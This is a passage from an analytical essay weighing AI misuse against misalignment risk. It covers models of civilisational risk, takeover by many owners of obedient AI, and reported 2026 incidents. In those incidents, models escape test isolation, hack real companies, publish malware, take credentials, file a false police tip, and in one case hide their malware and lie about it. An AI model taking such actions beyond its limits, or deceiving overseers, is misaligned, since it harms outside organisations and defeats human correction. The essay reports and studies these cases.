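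Sotos replies that a world with 50,000 dangerous people is nearer and more probable than software that wants to kill everyone. He relies on the 180,000 people who have written papers on genetic techniques. He accepts, however, that a person counts only if they know how to end civilisation and can do it. The following table applies his formula to several values of N, with P fixed at one in a million. The top row assumes that one in a hundred of the 180,000 qualifies.

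| People able to end civilisation | Median without the machine | Median with a machine at 5% a year | Machine's share of yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 385 years | 13 years | 97% |
| 3,000 | 231 years | 13 years | 94% |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 9 years | 63% |
| 180,000 | 4 years | 3 years | 22% |

The machine matters little only in the bottom row, where civilisation is already in desperate trouble.

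The 5% is no better founded than the one in a million. Sotos adapted it from a 2008 survey in which researchers gave 5% odds that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100. To be generous to the opposing view, he turned 5% over 92 years into 5% every year. Spreading the survey's 5% evenly over the 92 years would shorten the median only from 231 years to about 195. But the survey's figure also includes the chance that nobody builds such a machine by 2100, so it understates how dangerous one would be once it existed. The machine is either a minor addition to the problem or nearly all of it, depending on which guess is used, and the formula provides no way to tell which guess is better.

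### The ceiling on total risk

Another of Sotos's arguments holds even if the machine is very dangerous. Total risk can't exceed 100%, so if 3,000 unrestrained biologists already gave civilisation a 99% chance of ending within 20 years, even the most hostile machine could add at most one percentage point.

This is correct, but the argument also applies in reverse. If a machine were almost certain to end civilisation, malicious people could add little to that risk.

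It also gives a misleading idea of what prevention is worth. Civilisation has to survive both dangers, so if they are independent, its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each. Suppose it has a 10% chance of surviving misuse and a 50% chance of surviving misalignment, which gives a 5% chance of surviving both. Eliminating misalignment would raise that to 10%, while eliminating misuse would raise it to 50%, so misuse is the better place to start. But once misuse is eliminated, eliminating misalignment adds 50 percentage points instead of five. Success against either danger makes work on the other more valuable. The larger danger limits the overall chance of survival, which is a reason to work on it first if both are about equally hard to reduce, but a poor reason to neglect the smaller one, especially when nobody knows which is larger.

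### Copies and new inventions

Counting a superintelligence as one actor is doubtful because software can copy itself. 3,000 independent copies, each as dangerous as one biologist, would halve the 231-year median, whereas a single copy would shorten it by 28 days. But copies with the same goals would probably be more like one actor that can work on thousands of plans at once, which suggests a much higher P.

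A machine might also invent means of destruction that people don't have. Sotos lists "new inventions" among his threats but says a superintelligence wouldn't need them, because engineered plagues and nuclear weapons would be enough. That is true only while those remain easy to use. If governments secured laboratories and weapons well enough to stop people, a machine that could invent something else would still be dangerous and would make up most of the remaining risk.

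Sotos is more persuasive about where to put the defences. He separates the mind behind an attack from the means it uses, and notes that Stalin's brain could not have killed a million people in two years if it had been in Switzerland. A superintelligence would likewise start with the tools that already exist. Even with a perfect plan, it might need seven billion doses of a new smallpox, and making them would take time, giving people a chance to interfere. Limiting access to the means works against any attacker, including one whose motives nobody understands.

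Sotos also expected people to get dangerous help from "savants", programs that far exceed human ability in one or a few fields, well before any machine excelled at everything. Specialised biological models fit this description. But the systems that helped beginners answer virology questions, and the one that built Firefox exploits for Epoch AI, are general-purpose models. The same progress that makes these models more useful to a malicious person also makes them more capable of doing damage without being asked to, so the time between the two dangers may be shorter than he expected.

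### Obedient AI in many hands

Solving misalignment could lead to a catastrophe caused by people. If developers learn to build AI that reliably does what its owner says, they may well prefer it to AI that serves humanity as a whole, because it looks easier to build and because people who run such projects tend to like being in charge.

The first owners could use their AI systems to stop anyone else from building one, but they might not. If progress is gradual, an early system would offer no quick, bloodless way to do so. Sabotaging a rival country's project could start a nuclear war, and the owners may not dare to try it. If they didn't stop others, the number of owners would grow until one of them ordered a system to hide, improve itself and take over. Everybody else could foresee this, so each owner would have a reason to strike first.

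The risk of a takeover depends heavily on the number of owners. Suppose each owner has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of ordering a takeover, and the order always works. With nine owners, the same as the number of countries with nuclear weapons, the median time until somebody takes over is 77 years. With 1,000 owners, it is a little over eight months. Nine governments might also negotiate a joint halt, which is hardly possible for everyone who can download a file and rent the machines to run it.

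This story has a tension. If striking first wins, an early owner could do it and stop the spread before it went far. But if even an early owner with a large lead can't hold back the others, it is unclear how a later one could conquer them. The story can still hold if an attack could succeed but would be extremely bloody, because decent owners would keep putting it off and leave it to the least scrupulous.

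The assumption that attacks always work is also questionable. Attackers may have a large advantage in biology, but not necessarily in every kind of conflict, and an aggressor would face all the other owners and their systems at once. An owner about to start a ruinous war might also hear from his own AI that cooperation would leave him better off. This advice would restrain someone who wants power or safety, but would do little to restrain someone who wants destruction. A few owners might therefore keep an uneasy peace for a long time, but a very large number would eventually include someone from Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

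People could also lose control without any attack. If owners keep handing decisions to AI because it makes better ones, AI might end up running most of the economy even though nobody ordered a takeover and no system violated its instructions. Neither malice nor misalignment describes that outcome well.

### Whether easier alignment makes misuse easier

In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose making AI easier to align by using language agents, which are programs built around a language model that keep their goals, plans and observations as ordinary text. Older systems learned from a numerical reward, which often went wrong. In one experiment, researchers wanted a machine to stack a red brick on a blue one and rewarded it for raising the bottom of the red brick, but it flipped the red brick over instead. In another,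 a program trained with few keys and many chests kept hoarding keys when there were few chests to open. A language agent can take the instruction in words and use common sense, and people can read its plans.

Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, accepts all this but warns that if language agents make it easier to align AI with human intentions, they also make it easier to align AI with harmful ones. More people will then build harmful systems, because many have reasons to and because a system that does what its user wants is more useful. Readable plans might even reassure a terrorist group that would otherwise hesitate to let a machine work on a biological weapon. Yum adds that more people will try if they believe alignment has become easy, even if it hasn't.

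The argument so far is sound. Yum goes further and suggests that language agents would probably do more harm than good, since some harms are irreversible, criminals face no regulators, and destroying is easier than maintaining. He compares possible benefits, such as better cancer detection, with possible harms, such as biological weapons and mass surveillance.

Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, objects that this compares the wrong things. The relevant comparison is between the chance of each outcome with alignment and its chance without it. Cancer detection and surveillance will improve whether or not anyone solves the alignment problem, so they are little evidence of the effect of solving it. Yum's list of harms also leaves out a catastrophe caused by misalignment, which language agents are supposed to prevent.

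Neither philosopher has evidence for the real probabilities, but invented figures can illustrate the comparison. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% from misalignment and 2% from misuse, and better alignment would change these to 3% and 6%. If the two risks are independent, better alignment lowers the total risk from 11.8% to 8.8%, so it is worth having even though it helps malicious people. If it instead raised the risk from misuse to 12%, the total would be 14.6%, and Yum would be right.

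Yum thinks misalignment is less dangerous than human malice mainly because its results are often harmless, as when a program writes nonsensical Christmas carols, whereas a system that faithfully serves a malicious person will almost always try to do harm. Kirk-Giannini replies that people who fear a catastrophe are worried about advanced systems that act competently in ways nobody intended. I don't think a list of comic failures by weak programs answers this, since a weak program couldn't have caused a catastrophe whatever its goals were.

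"Alignment" can also mean two different things: that an AI does what its owner wants, or that it has values that would make it refuse to help a murderer. Only the first makes misuse easier. The developer of a closed model can aim for both, but publishing the weights tends to undo the second, because users can remove the refusals. Yum's dilemma is therefore most serious for open-weight models. But his objection to limiting access to responsible users, that software leaks and malicious people lie about their intentions, applies to closed models too.

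### Harm that nobody asked for

Until recently the debate relied mostly on thought experiments and simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited an unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test, then entered Hugging Face's working systems. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

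All six were hacking exercises in which the model had to find a secret hidden on another machine. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, took credentials for its software and systems, and gained access to one of its databases, which held several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it identified the company as real in its written reasoning but continued the attack. Anthropic considers this the most serious of the three incidents.

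Claude Mythos 5 found a document with instructions for a fictional company's staff to install software that didn't exist, so it wrote a malicious program with that name and published it on the public registry for the Python programming language. It needed an email address to open an account there. After trying and failing to get money for a phone number to register one, it found an email provider that didn't require a phone number. The program was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's passwords to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the program on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

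An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it worked out that the target was real. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, however, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents not only to poor security but also to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

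The UK's AISI had a similar experience when it ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, and that AISI had deliberately left the internet connected. The Record reports that in one case a user of the code-sharing site GitHub publicly identified an agent's malware. The agent rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence, said it had included the malware by accident, and arranged fake endorsements timed to look independent.

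That is the most troubling of these cases, because people can correct a system only if they can find out what it has done. The agent's deception still served its assigned challenge, so it is not evidence of a separate, hidden aim.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

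In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. It found a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out filling in forms. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

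Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic classes most of the behaviours in the October report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. In an earlier example of the same pattern, a user asked a version of Claude Mythos Preview to delete some files but forgot to provide the tool for it, so the model emptied the files instead. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes Anthropic as fairly confident that such behaviour comes from attempts to finish the user's task rather than from an unrelated hidden goal.

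These incidents are good evidence that AI can harm outsiders when nobody involved wants it to, so removing every malicious user would not remove all the danger. They are weak evidence that models have lasting goals of their own. The evidence would be much stronger if a model had kept working towards the same unwanted end across unrelated tasks, at the expense of what its users had asked for, but no model in these incidents did. Most of the explanations also come from the company that built the models, though it has given the research group METR wide access for an independent investigation, according to Anthropic.

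A model without a hidden goal can still be dangerous. The paperclip machine has no hidden goal. It does what somebody told it to do, without regard for anything else, and a model willing to do harm to complete a narrow task has a small version of the same fault. It is uncertain whether the fault grows or shrinks as models improve. The newest of the three models in the July report was the only one that stopped, but Anthropic itself warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

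The harm so far has also been small relative to what people have deliberately done with AI. One extortionist used Claude against at least 17 organisations, compared with three in Anthropic's July report, and the false tip is trivial next to millions of sexual deepfakes. This is a fair measure of the two dangers today, but it is a poor guide to how they will compare once models can do far more without supervision.

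An AI agent that looks for a way around every obstacle increases both dangers, because it is more likely to overstep its instructions and it makes up for many would-be attackers' lack of patience. Training a model to stop at a restriction would help with both, but a user who has the weights could retrain it to keep going.

Some safeguards protect against both misuse and unintended harm. Anthropic says that the filters on its public models, which it had switched off for the July tests, would have blocked what the models did. This gives some support to the hope, expressed in the 2022 essay, that work against misuse would also reduce unintended harm. But that support doesn't extend to downloaded weights, which come without the filters.

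Closed models also leave records that the developer can search. Anthropic found the July incidents by rereading old transcripts, and it stopped all its hacking tests the day it started that review. Even so, the Philadelphia police didn't hear until October about a tip sent on 18 July. If an open-weight model did the same on a private computer, its developer would have no transcript to read.
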